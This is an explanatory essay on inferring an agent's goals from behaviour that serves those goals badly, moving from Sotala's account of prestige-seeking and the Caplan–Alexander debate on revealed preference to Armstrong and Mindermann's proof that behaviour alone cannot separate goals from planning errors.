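# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour that serves them badly, and settling conflicts between its parts

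## How can behaviour that fails to reach a goal be evidence of that goal?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. People do this constantly with one another and with their pets, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have developed formal methods for it. A goal is easy to infer when the agent achieves it. Someone who fills a glass with water and drinks it wanted water. The inference is harder when an agent works hard and ends up with something that hardly anyone would want.

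Behaviour that fails to reach a goal can still show what the goal is. Suppose a visitor pushes at a door that opens the other way, pushes harder, steps back to look for a handle, and walks in when someone opens it from inside. Every attempt failed, but no onlooker would doubt that the visitor wanted to get in, because the attempts were all directed at that outcome, changed when they did not work, and stopped once the visitor was inside. Getting in was the visitor's *goal*, which is what a system directs its behaviour towards, whether or not it gets there. Pushing was the visitor's *strategy* for reaching that goal, and a poor one for that door.

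The door is an easy case because the wish to enter is ordinary and the mistake is small. When a larger failure takes years, an observer may reasonably wonder whether the person ever had the goal.

### Three episodes and an explanation

Kaj Sotala's essay *The curse of identity* (2011), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes three such cases from Sotala's own life. When he began university in 2006, he believed that the Singularity, the expected arrival of machines more intelligent than people, was the most important thing facing humanity. He wanted to become able to help, so he tried to study as much as possible and attempted twice the recommended course load. Because he had a history of procrastination, he also taught himself to feel guilty whenever he was relaxing. Within a year or two he burned out, and he had not fully recovered when he wrote the essay. His Bachelor's degree took five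 years, the official target time for a Bachelor's and a Master's together.

A few years into this he helped found the Finnish Pirate Party, and the other members, who liked some of his writings, elected him spokesman. He writes well when he has time to think, but he hates talking to strangers on the phone, finds eye contact distracting, and tends to start a sentence two or three times before he is happy with it. As spokesman, he had to give statements to reporters ten seconds after their calls woke him and answer unfamiliar criticisms in live interviews. By his own estimate, he had noticeably damaged the party by the time he delegated most of the work.

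The last episode is a near miss. In 2010 Sotala was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and ended up helping its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky write a book. He mostly sat beside Yudkowsky to make sure the writing got done, while surfing the internet or playing a computer game, and offered suggestions when asked. The work left Sotala tired and rather unhappy because he felt that anyone could have done it. His colleague Anna Salamon pointed out that this might be exactly why he was useful there, since most people will prefer to do something else if they think anyone could do the job.

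According to Sotala, his brain "automatically and invisibly re-interpreted" each goal he had set. Becoming useful turned into spending every waking hour at work, and advancing a party turned into being its spokesman. Helping with research turned into writing papers, or doing something else that few others could do. All the replacements give the impression of prestigious work for a cause. He attributes the switch to mental modules that evolved to impress people, gather allies and subvert the modules holding a person's conscious beliefs.

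The argument needs only *parts*, meaning subsystems of an agent that push behaviour in their own direction. A part need not be a definite piece of anatomy, which the word "module" suggests, or a second mind. For example, a fear of the dentist is a part that keeps a person with toothache from phoning the dentist, although the same person wants the tooth fixed. Parts act through the *motivational system*, the machinery that turns expected rewards and threats into urges to act, such as the urge to go into a bakery after smelling bread.

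John Bargh, a psychologist at Yale University, and a co-author have proposed something similar on other grounds. Their Selfish Goal model treats goals as psychological processes that can operate without awareness and pull a person in contradictory directions. Once active, a goal promotes its own completion, not necessarily the person's overall interests. Their "goal" is therefore close to what this report calls a part, together with the outcome that part pushes for. If the model is right, a drive for status could well have controlled Sotala's timetable in ways that harmed Sotala, but it would not follow that the drive succeeded in gaining status.

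One aim can also replace another in a less sinister way, through a *proxy*. This is a measurable or felt stand-in for a goal, as looking busy is for getting work done. *The gap between prestige and impact*, an essay on careers meant to do good, gives the example of someone who wants to write a bestselling novel. It is hard to find out before publication whether a draft will sell, so the writer aims for a novel that he or she thinks is great, which is quick to check. A proxy becomes a problem when it stops tracking the goal, and the essay includes prestige within a community among the proxies for impact that can drift in this way. Similarly, a student who cannot tell whether he is becoming useful may aim to work all the time, because he can tell whether he is doing that.

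Sotala's three episodes are at best suggestive evidence of a hidden drive. He chose them after the fact to illustrate a pattern he already believed in, and he gives no measurements for the further cases he lists, such as would-be authors who never polish their writing and charities that cannot fill their dull jobs. He also warns that a person may react to his hypothesis by taking only the least prestigious work available, to prove that prestige does not matter to him, and he counts this as prestige-seeking too. If both glamorous and drab choices confirm the hypothesis, an observer can learn very little from the choice of work alone.

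### Prestige, badly pursued

The first comment under the essay, by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the forum, accepts the hidden drive and raises a different difficulty. Taking extra years to graduate is not prestigious, and neither is damaging one's own cause. Help with a book, on the other hand, would have earned Sotala at least an acknowledgement, and later the chance to boast of having done important work that nobody else wanted. So if his brain was optimising for prestige, Dai concluded, it was doing so incorrectly. (Dai went on to suggest pursuing prestige and the cause together, deliberately, while admitting to having little data for the idea.)

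An *optimiser* is a system that chooses whichever of its available means bring about more of some outcome. A driver who checks the traffic before choosing a route is optimising for a short journey. A poor optimiser also aims at an outcome but chooses means that achieve little of it, like a driver who crosses town for cheaper petrol and uses up the saving on fuel for the trip. Dai in effect claimed that Sotala's drive for prestige was a poor optimiser.

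Another commenter doubted that Sotala had failed to gain prestige. Readers might have thought more of him for being so devoted that he wrecked his health, and less of him for a minor role in someone else's book, in which case the burnout would have been worthwhile after all. Someone else disagreed, saying they were more impressed by people who graduate quickly. Sotala replied that what mattered was what the person himself considers prestigious, whatever other people think, and added that he had felt quite strongly about graduating quickly.

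Judging a person by a private standard makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since an observer can always suppose that the student privately admired exhaustion. But Sotala also reported what his private standard was, and by that standard he failed. Elsewhere in the discussion he sided with Dai and described how the failure came about. He had gone with the first cliché of prestige that his brain associated with the task, without asking whether it would lead to any prestige. He had also believed, not quite consciously, that if he did not win prestige this way he would not win it at all, so he pushed his doubts aside. A system can aim at a goal and miss it in this way when it copies a picture of success instead of predicting the results of its actions, as a better system would.

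### Three readings of the overworked student

A student enrols for double the normal load, cannot rest without guilt, burns out and graduates late. An observer can explain his behaviour in three ways.

He may have had a different goal and pursued it well. PJ Eby, who teaches self-help techniques, takes this view of a similar student in the passage that opens Sotala's essay. The student claims to be studying to improve his chances on the job market. Eby expects that he really wants to appear to be the sort of person who would do that. In Eby's view, suffering over his failure to work lets the student feel like that person without doing the work, which Eby calls "a pretty optimal solution". A commenter named muflax extended the idea with an imaginary program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Backstabbing is a major goal in the program's code, but the component that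 talks to the other players has no access to that fact, which makes its lies more convincing. Few people would call the program faulty, and muflax asked why we should call a person faulty who seeks status efficiently and sincerely believes that he is after something else.

On this reading, the student is after the strain itself and accepts the late degree as a consequence. He should then show little interest in which courses he actually needs. An offer that would get him the degree sooner and with less effort should not appeal to him, and if someone proves to him that a lighter load is faster, he should find a reason to keep the heavy one. He should also be content, at some level, with the outcome. Much depends on muflax's word "efficiently", and Dai's objection applies here, because Sotala's student lost the quick degree that he himself would have found impressive.

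Or he may have had a reasonable goal and pursued it badly. The goal could be the one he professes, to become capable of useful work, or it could be the admiration of people he respects. Work that nobody will ever hear about should attract him if he wants to be capable and bore him if he wants to be admired. With either goal, he should be dismayed by the result and see it as a failure by his own standards. Good information about what works should also change what he does, at least once he connects it with his own case.

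The remaining possibility is that by the second year he was working out of habit and no longer had a goal. Sotala says he trained himself to feel guilty when he was not working, which explains how such a habit could operate. After enough training, an idle afternoon makes him feel guilty and the guilt sends him back to his desk, whether or not this helps his degree. We would expect such a student to feel guilty on holiday too, and in the week after his last exam, when he has nothing left to study for. He may fully agree with the argument for resting and still be unable to rest, so changing his surroundings might help him more than persuading him.

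Each reading can be true of a different period in the same person's life. When a student chooses a double course load at the start of term, it makes sense to ask what the choice was meant to achieve. The guilt the student feels on a Sunday eighteen months later may be only an after-effect of that choice.

A later observation of Sotala's bears on whether such behaviour is a poor strategy or a pure habit. Around the time of the essay, he was struggling with a plan to study a great deal of mathematics and mathematical AI, the field his brain had labelled the most prestigious. He reported that when he noticed he had been aiming at prestige rather than at what he was comparatively good at, it felt as if a burden had been lifted, and he saw that he could take easier courses and so finish his Master's degree. He also told muflax that he had stopped this particular form of the behaviour when he realised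 he was doing it. Such a change is more likely if the behaviour was a poor strategy than if it was a pure habit, since understanding a habit does not usually end it.

Someone who thinks the behaviour served a hidden goal well could still reply that self-deception works only while it goes unnoticed, so Sotala had to find a new source of status once he had seen through the old one. Sotala partly concedes this, since he did not claim to have left status behind and mentioned that he was regularly refreshing the page to see whether the essay had gained more upvotes. His report is some evidence that the behaviour was a poor strategy, but it does not settle the matter, because it is one man's account of his own motives, given to an audience whose approval he wanted.

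### What hangs on the choice

Each reading suggests a different response from the student's tutor. If the student is getting what he wants, a lesson in planning his courses won't help him, and any disagreement with him is about whether he should want that. If he is pursuing a reasonable goal badly, the lesson may be what he needs, and accusing him of never caring about the work would be false and hurtful. If he is acting out of habit, neither the lesson nor the accusation addresses what keeps him at his desk.

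The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A tutor who wrongly decides that the student only wants to look dedicated will probably give up on someone who could have used help. Wrongly crediting him with a sound goal does less harm, because the tutor only wastes time by continuing to offer advice he has no use for. The worst outcome may come from a helper who takes the behaviour at face value, concludes that the student wants to work every waking hour, and finds him a third set of courses.

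## Do people's actions show what they really want?

Economists often take behaviour at face value as a matter of method, much like the helper who finds the overworked student more courses. They infer a *revealed preference*, which is the preference an observer attributes to someone by assuming that the person chose what he or she wanted.

### Preferences without psychology

The method goes back to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson. Economists had explained purchases by *utility*, the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good, but they had no convincing way to measure it. If the only evidence that a coat gives a woman utility is that she bought it, the utility cannot explain why she bought it. Samuelson objected that even the most modern analysis of his day showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to build the theory of demand on observable purchases.

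His main assumption, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that people choose consistently. Suppose a shopper buys x on a day when he could have afforded y instead. This reveals that he prefers x to y, so he must not buy y on another day when he could afford x. In symbols, if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y, where p and q are the prices on the days he buys x and y respectively, and p·y is the cost of y at prices p. *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory* (Ostapiuk, 2022) explains that when someone's choices meet this and related conditions, an economist can put all the options in a single order and describe the person as always taking the highest one available.

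A man has twenty pounds left on Friday evening and can buy either whisky or his family's groceries. He buys whisky. Under revealed preference theory, this means he prefers whisky to groceries. He may have promised himself he would buy the groceries, or wrongly expected the whisky to give him a pleasant evening, but the inference uses only what he bought. Because his choice is the only evidence of what he wanted, it can't also show that he chose something he didn't want. If he buys groceries the following Friday at the same prices, his choices are inconsistent, but they don't show which one was the mistake. If he makes the same mistake every week, his choices are consistent and the mistake can't be detected.

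The economist Amartya Sen criticised this way of thinking over two decades, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In a 1977 passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says that economists expect one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks. One ordering cannot do them all for the man with the whisky if he thinks that he should have bought the groceries.

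Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that an observer cannot even judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or norms. A guest who takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one, seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing. His choices are consistent if he is being polite by not taking the last apple.

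Revealed preference can still be useful. An economist predicting how much whisky a shop will sell after a tax rise does not need to know which customers will regret buying it. Samuelson was less hostile to psychology than his reputation suggests. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured a theory in which people have utilities, though only as rankings. Revealed preference becomes misleading when someone treats the ranking inferred from a buyer's choices as a full account of what the buyer wants.

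### The repentant drunk

The economist Bryan Caplan treats people's choices as a better guide to what they want than their words. On his blog, Caplan (2007) argued that much, perhaps most, talk of self-control problems reflects *social desirability bias*, the tendency to say what listeners approve of. His example is a man whose drinking has cost him his wife and children. Suppose he prefers alcohol to them. People will be horrified if he admits this but will pity him if he calls himself a fool, and he can go on drinking either way. His remorse is therefore poor evidence that he wants to stop.

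The example draws on a distinction between constraints and preferences from the theory of consumer choice. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) illustrates it in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, in a summary that Caplan accepts as fair. People who don't buy a Ferrari because they can't afford one face a *constraint*, while people who could afford one but would rather have other things are following a *preference*. Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, argues that physical illness mostly tightens constraints, since a paralysed man cannot walk however much he wants to. He sees most mental disorders as unusual preferences that other people dislike. On his account, alcoholism is a very strong taste for alcohol, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety.

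Caplan offers the "gun-to-the-head test" for doubtful cases. If different incentives alone would change what a person does, the person could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Threatening a paralysed man with a gun won't make him walk, but Caplan expects it would make an alcoholic put down the glass. He adds that much milder incentives often suffice. People buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and many heavy users of drugs and alcohol stop when a treatment programme pays them a moderate sum to stop.

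### Drinking under the test

The evidence that drinkers respond to incentives refutes a literal reading of "I can't stop drinking", but it is much weaker evidence that they want to drink. Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, points out that incentives can also change how someone responds to an itch. When he had shingles he scratched himself constantly, but with a gun to his head he would have sat on his hands and suffered. Someone with a migraine would likewise go to a loud, bright party to avoid being shot. Caplan's reasoning would imply that Alexander had a taste for scratching and that the person with the migraine has a taste for dark rooms.

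Caplan argued that influenza changes both preferences and abilities, since he can lift less weight when he is ill. Alexander replied that people mind the flu because they feel too ill to work, not because they can lift less. The test classifies feeling too ill to work as a preference.

In his own account, Alexander distinguishes preferences that a person endorses from urges that he would rather not have. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a man's wish to stay sober and look after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug lowers the urge to 180. Joining Alcoholics Anonymous, where his standing among friends depends on sobriety, raises the wish to 120, and therapy and a warning from his boss raise it to 150. He then deposits $20,000 that he will lose if he drinks and reads a book on how to think about choices over time. These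 raise the wish to 190, and he stays sober. Months later a friend dies, the urge returns to 200, his wish falls to 170 as he stops going to meetings, and he relapses.

In this model, a gun puts an enormous weight on one side of the scale, so we learn little from it about the ordinary balance. The man's opinion of drinking never changes in the story, but an observer who trusted only his actions would have to conclude that he came to prefer sobriety and then changed his mind. Alexander agrees with Caplan that people do whatever they feel most strongly moved to do. He objects only to calling the strongest pull what the person wants.

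Caplan can also accept that the drinker is sincere. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, his reply to the 2015 essay, he says that "I have a disease" is so convenient an excuse that heavy drinkers offer it without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. Alexander had described an alcoholic who attends meetings for three years, binges once and attempts suicide out of shame. Caplan answers that people often feel inner conflict and remorse without being ill, as Judas did after betraying Jesus. Caplan may be right about illness, but the example counts against social desirability as an explanation of the man's remorse, because someone who only wanted to make a good impression would be unlikely to attempt suicide.

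### Attention under the test

ADHD is a harder case for the test because the trouble does not lie in any single choice. Caplan observes that nobody accuses a boy diagnosed with ADHD of forgetting to play video games, and concludes that "forgetful" often means avoiding what one dislikes. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada explains the disorder differently in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (2022). Whispers in the hallway, possible text messages and stray thoughts distract everyone all day, and people suppress most of these distractions to stay on task. Someone with ADHD also suppresses most of them, but either has more of them or fails to suppress them a little more often.

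Small differences in how often a person resists distraction add up. If 300 distractions arise in a working day and a person resists 99 per cent of them, three get through. At 95 per cent, fifteen do, which may be enough to ruin a piece of work that needs unbroken concentration. Threatening the person with a gun would probably help them resist the next distraction, but they would most likely have resisted that one anyway. The threat does not test whether they can keep this up for months without it.

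Sripada also asks why people with ADHD go to clinics month after month for demanding treatment if they most prefer to be distracted. Social pressure does not explain it, because the trouble that distraction causes with other people is part of what they choose when they choose distraction. If they prefer distraction despite that trouble, they have no reason to seek treatment, and if they prefer to concentrate, then on Caplan's theory they should do so.

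Caplan allows that people can wish they had different preferences. He could add that a patient prefers treatment on the morning of her appointment and distraction in the afternoon, and gets what she prefers each time. But she would then have two alternating sets of preferences, and Caplan doubts that such "multiple selves" matter much in practice. So Sripada has the stronger argument about ADHD. Caplan's suspicion may still be right about some people who say they cannot concentrate, but the test does not identify them.

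### The Cynic and the Naive

Alexander's 2009 essay *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* discusses *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgement. It contrasts two theories of why a drinker keeps drinking. According to the Naive Theory, he really wants to stop, but an unconscious force takes control of his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind produces a false wish to stop because it makes a better impression.

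If the cynic means that the drinker is knowingly lying, the theories predict different things. A liar has no reason to struggle when nobody is looking, but Alexander says he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. So he supposes the cynic means that people deceive themselves, because believing their own excuses makes them more convincing. Both theories then describe a conscious mind that determines what the person says and an unconscious one that determines what he does, and they differ only in which mind's preference counts as real.

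Alexander sides with the conscious mind because, he says, it can be rational, is informed by morality and has experiences, while the unconscious mind has none of these features. His conclusion does not quite follow. The conscious mind's ability to reason is a good reason to let it decide how to act, but does not show that it is right about the person's aims. By his own account, it may hold its beliefs because they impress other people. And although a craving may start outside awareness, the person feels it consciously, and feels it more if he resists. So if a preference deserves sympathy because it is experienced, the craving deserves some too.

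His later appeal to endorsement avoids part of this problem, since a person can examine an urge and still reject it. But people may also reject an urge because their community has taught them to. Alexander raises the case of gay people in a traditional religious community who would rather be straight. Caplan asks whether a gay teenager who would take a pill to become straight is therefore ill. It would be rash to assume that the teenager's conscious wish is his real preference and that his attraction is not part of what he really wants.

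### muflax's objection

The same disagreement arose in the comments on Sotala's essay, where several people told muflax that they did not want to be like the Diplomacy program. One said he would gladly take a pill that made him care about improving the world. muflax answered that the commenter already had that pill, since he could just do what he wanted. muflax argued that a person is an algorithm, and that an algorithm cannot do one thing while wanting another: "The agent is its behavior." On that view, a hidden status-seeker who succeeds has no problem to solve.

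One reply was that a person contains many modules, and the conscious ones often don't determine what the person does. Calling the modules' combined output "what you want" is then like including the body in the total and concluding that a paraplegic who stays in his wheelchair doesn't want to walk. Someone else remarked that one could equally combine the modules of everyone in Massachusetts and call the output what they want.

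The comparison with paralysis refutes the general principle, because the paralysed man wants something that his behaviour never shows. It does not tell us whether an unproductive student resembles him, and muflax cited Caplan's distinction between preferences and constraints. Sotala replied that someone who does only prestigious work for a charity may simply prefer it, but a half-motivated student needs far more time and energy than others to do the same studying, which Sotala counted as a constraint. But muflax still saw this as dislike of hard work, with some suffering for show. And if the student's parts did disagree, why should anyone side with the part that complains?

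That question deserves an answer, which neither slogan about the self provides. But in the same discussion, muflax granted that an agent has a real problem if it tries to achieve a goal and is bad at it. By that standard, the student has a problem if his drive for status was ineffective at gaining it, as Wei Dai argued.

### Paying for fewer choices

Some people act to prevent their own later actions. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. *The Intimate Contest for Self Command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a smoker who grinds up his cigarettes in disgust and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. A *commitment device* is an arrangement someone makes in advance to restrict or penalise what he will do later. Paying for one is stronger evidence that he wants to restrain himself than expressing regret.

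Caplan agrees that such purchases would be evidence of what people really want, but argues that few people make them. In 2007 he predicted that stickK, a company whose customers forfeit money if they miss their own targets, would remain a niche business. In 2014 he noted on Econlib that its website reported about $17 million at stake, which he called an abject failure by national standards. He reasoned that if most drinkers and overeaters really wanted to change, they would sign up.

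Low demand for commitment contracts has other explanations. Alexander notes that whatever keeps a person from studying can also keep him from signing a contract to study. A commenter under Caplan's 2007 post adds that someone who expects to fail would suffer the penalty on top of the failure itself. That expectation can be realistic. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, found that 55 per cent of bank clients who took up a savings commitment defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too weak to keep them saving.

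People may also get commitment devices without looking for them. In his lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), the economist David Laibson argues that employers, schools and other institutions impose many rules that help people with self-control, without advertising them as such. For example, a student gets a commitment device by enrolling on a course with weekly deadlines.

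In studies where researchers offered commitment contracts with penalties, about 35 per cent of people accepted on average. But acceptance is also noisy evidence. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered contracts for going to the gym more often and contracts for going less often. About half of those who took the first kind also took the second, so they cannot all have been trying to stop themselves from being lazy later. Some buyers surely do want to change, but neither the size of the market nor acceptance of a single contract reliably measures how many.

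Even when a commitment is sincere, it is still unclear which wish should prevail. Ostapiuk recounts Schelling's example of Captain Ahab, whose crewmen hold him down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop but is later glad to be alive. Schelling points out that Ahab is no longer in pain when he gives thanks, and admits that he does not know how to weigh Ahab's pleas against his later gratitude.

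### What if the acting part is wrong?

All these arguments are about whether the part of a person that speaks or the part that acts represents the person. They all start from the premise that the acting part gets what it wants. Caplan's drunk wants whisky and enjoys it, and in the Naive Theory the unconscious mind wins and the conscious mind loses out. But a man who drinks to calm his nerves may find them worse the next morning. His drinking then fails both the part that drove him to drink and the part that wanted to stop.

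A comment under Alexander's 2009 essay imagines a hungry rat that sees food on the other side of an electrified floor and wants to avoid both hunger and shocks. A clever rat crosses at once, since it will have to cross eventually. A very stupid one notices that stepping onto the floor adds the pain of the shock to the hunger it already feels, so it steps back every time and starves. An economist who recorded its choices would conclude that it preferred starvation to a brief shock, although it was trying to limit its discomfort and ended up with far more.

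## Why can behaviour alone not separate a goal from the mistakes made in pursuing it?

The starving rat makes the same movements whether it prefers hunger to a shock or is bad at avoiding discomfort. An observer who picks the second explanation has assumed something about how rats choose. Computer scientists meet the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring goals. Most of these methods assume that the agent acts as well as possible, apart from some random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without any such assumption, behaviour alone rules out no goal.

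### Splitting behaviour in two

A *policy*, written π, lists what an agent would do in every situation it could meet. The overworked student's policy, for example, includes what he would do if he won the lottery, even if he never wins. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how good it is for the agent. A *planner*, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward function into exactly the agent's policy.

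Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and how the world responds to each action, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

This is a *no-free-lunch* result, a proof that no method of inference works without assumptions. The observer is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and has to name the first. Any number is possible, because the second can make up the difference.

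### The student on a Sunday evening

The planner in the proof is absurd, but there are many other ways to split the same behaviour. Suppose the student is exhausted on a Sunday evening and chooses to study rather than rest. All four combinations in the table explain this choice.

| Planner | Reward for studying | Reward for resting | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Studies |
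| Indifferent: studies whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Studies |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Studies |
| Biased: adds 2 to the reward for studying, then takes the higher | 0 | 1 | Studies |

The biased planner is an ordinary explanation for comparison, in which rest would do the student more good but he overrates effort. The other three are small versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. With the perfect planner, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the student does and 0 to everything else, which implies he wanted the exhaustion and the late degree and has never made a mistake. This is an extreme form of revealed preference. With the indifferent planner, the student wants nothing and runs through a fixed list of actions, which is an extreme form of habit. With the perverse planner, he always does what is worst for him. This pair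 reverses the sign of both the rewards and the rule for choosing used with the perfect planner, so it produces the same behaviour.

More observation does not remove these explanations. Suppose a tutor shows the student that a lighter load is faster, and he drops half his courses. This fits a sensible goal pursued with a poor strategy, but it also fits the perfect planner if the reward function gives 1 to overwork before the conversation and 1 to dropping courses after it. The indifferent planner fits too, once the new behaviour is added to its list. Sotala's relief at taking easier courses therefore supports the "poor strategy" reading only if we assume that learning a better method does not usually change a person's goal. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from observing his behaviour.

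Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, so an observer need not know whether the true rewards are twice as large. Not knowing the planner does much more harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by *regret*, the gap between the best score available and the score someone actually gets, and use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large it can be.

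Suppose a helper who does not know the student's reward function chooses a course of action that scores v under a reward function R, where the best possible score is M and the worst is m. If R is correct, the helper's regret is M − v. If −R is correct, every score changes sign, so the best possible score is −m and the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Since the student's behaviour fits both R and −R, even the most cautious choice could be badly wrong.

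### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many explanations fit the facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity explains why nobody would seriously propose the perverse planner. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A million nines have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity.

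Take any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns them into the policy π, so π is at most slightly more complex than they are. Another short instruction turns π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner it is "return π whatever the input", with a reward of zero everywhere, and for the perfect planner it is "reward an action with 1 if it matches π and with 0 otherwise". Putting these steps together gives

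K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, where c is the length of the extra instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, or within a few instructions of them.

The same reasoning applies if we reverse all the rewards in the biased explanation, so that resting earns −1 and studying 0, and have the planner flip the signs back before it adds its 2 for studying. It still compares 2 with 1, and the student still studies. The new explanation is barely longer than the old one, but in it rest is the worse of the two options for him. Simplicity therefore gives a helper almost no guidance about whether to help him rest or keep him from resting.

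Both results assume a reasonable programming language, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct explanation as a single symbol and makes all the others very long, but they would already have to know which explanation was correct. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. The indifferent planner needs only the simplest possible reward function, and the perfect planner is very simple, so each limit still allows one or the other.

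They conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that assumes a perfect planner needs no such detail, because it counts nothing people do as an error. People also disagree about what counts as an error, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements, so a sensible split between goals and errors seems to involve choices that behaviour does not settle. People have studied human rationality for centuries, and nobody has found a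 simple way to derive such a split from behaviour.

These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the behaviour itself, and human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that reproduces a person's actions might compute them from that person's real goals and biases. For example, the shortest way to list every move a chess program would make is probably to give the program itself, including its method for scoring positions and its limited search. If the same is true of people, the degenerate explanations would have to contain the sensible one, so they would be slightly longer. The conjecture may still be true of people, because their brains need not have one component for goals and another for planning. But even if the sensible explanation is shorter, the difference is only a few instructions, and a different programming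 language could reverse the order.

This ambiguity also arises in physics, but it matters more for the helper. The theory "The universe began empty, and a law lists everything that happened afterwards" fits all the observations too. But physicists who chose wrongly between two theories that agree about every possible experiment would never make a false prediction. The helper's explanations agree about everything the student would ever do, yet they imply opposite ways of treating him.

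People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

### Doing better than the person

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion from a practical direction. His essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* discusses a plan to make AI systems useful by having them observe what people say and do, infer what they want, and help them get it. To isolate the difficulty, he assumes that the system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regards even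 this "easy" version of the problem as wide open.

With such a table, a system can imitate the person perfectly, including the mistakes. A perfect copy of the overworked student would enrol for a double load and burn out. To do better than the student, the system needs a model of his errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", so that it can decide which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes.

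Improving a model's predictions, the usual approach in machine learning, doesn't help here, because a model that treats the double load as a mistake and one that treats it as the student's aim can predict his enrolment equally well. A principled account of what the brain is optimising might not help much either. Christiano thinks the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what someone trying to help the student needs to know.

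Christiano accepts that inference works in narrow domains, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. A driver wants to reach a destination, for example, and an occasional wrong turn is easy to recognise as a mistake. Designing a city or running a company has such wide consequences that it is hard to say what a faultless person would have done. Christiano's claim is weaker than the no-free-lunch theorem because he does not say that the problem is impossible. But it applies even to someone who is willing to make assumptions, because describing how people fall short of their goals may be as hard as describing everything they do.

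### Looking inside

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that behaviour was the wrong place to look for an agent's desires. In the reader's example, an agent has two desires, X and Y, but a mechanism lets through only the actions that serve X, so nothing the agent does will ever reveal Y. The reader suggested that people may be somewhat like this, since they keep themselves from acting on some desires or even talking about them. Such desires might be visible in the structure of the brain even though they are absent from the policy.

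One reply doubted that Y would be a real goal worth serving, because it could just as well be a pretence, and asked how anyone could tell the two apart by inspecting a brain. Another reply accepted that people hide some desires, but said that inspection would not be enough without working out what the person would do in other circumstances.

The objection is right that two systems can behave identically but differ inside, so an inspector has evidence that an observer of behaviour lacks. This matters for an agent made of parts, because a fear that always loses to a stronger drive may never show in the agent's behaviour. The further reply is also right, since the blocked mechanism presumably counts as a desire for Y because it would produce Y if unblocked.

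Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what inspecting an agent's program can reveal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the better hand wins. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to flatter Bob. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites.

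The programs are easy to interpret because their variables have names such as "card estimate". A brain has no such labels, and a program's labels may be misleading. The inspector must work out what each internal signal stands for, and then which signals belong to the goal and which to the planning. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but we still couldn't infer what she wants from her play without assumptions about how she plans.

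### When the observer knows the planner

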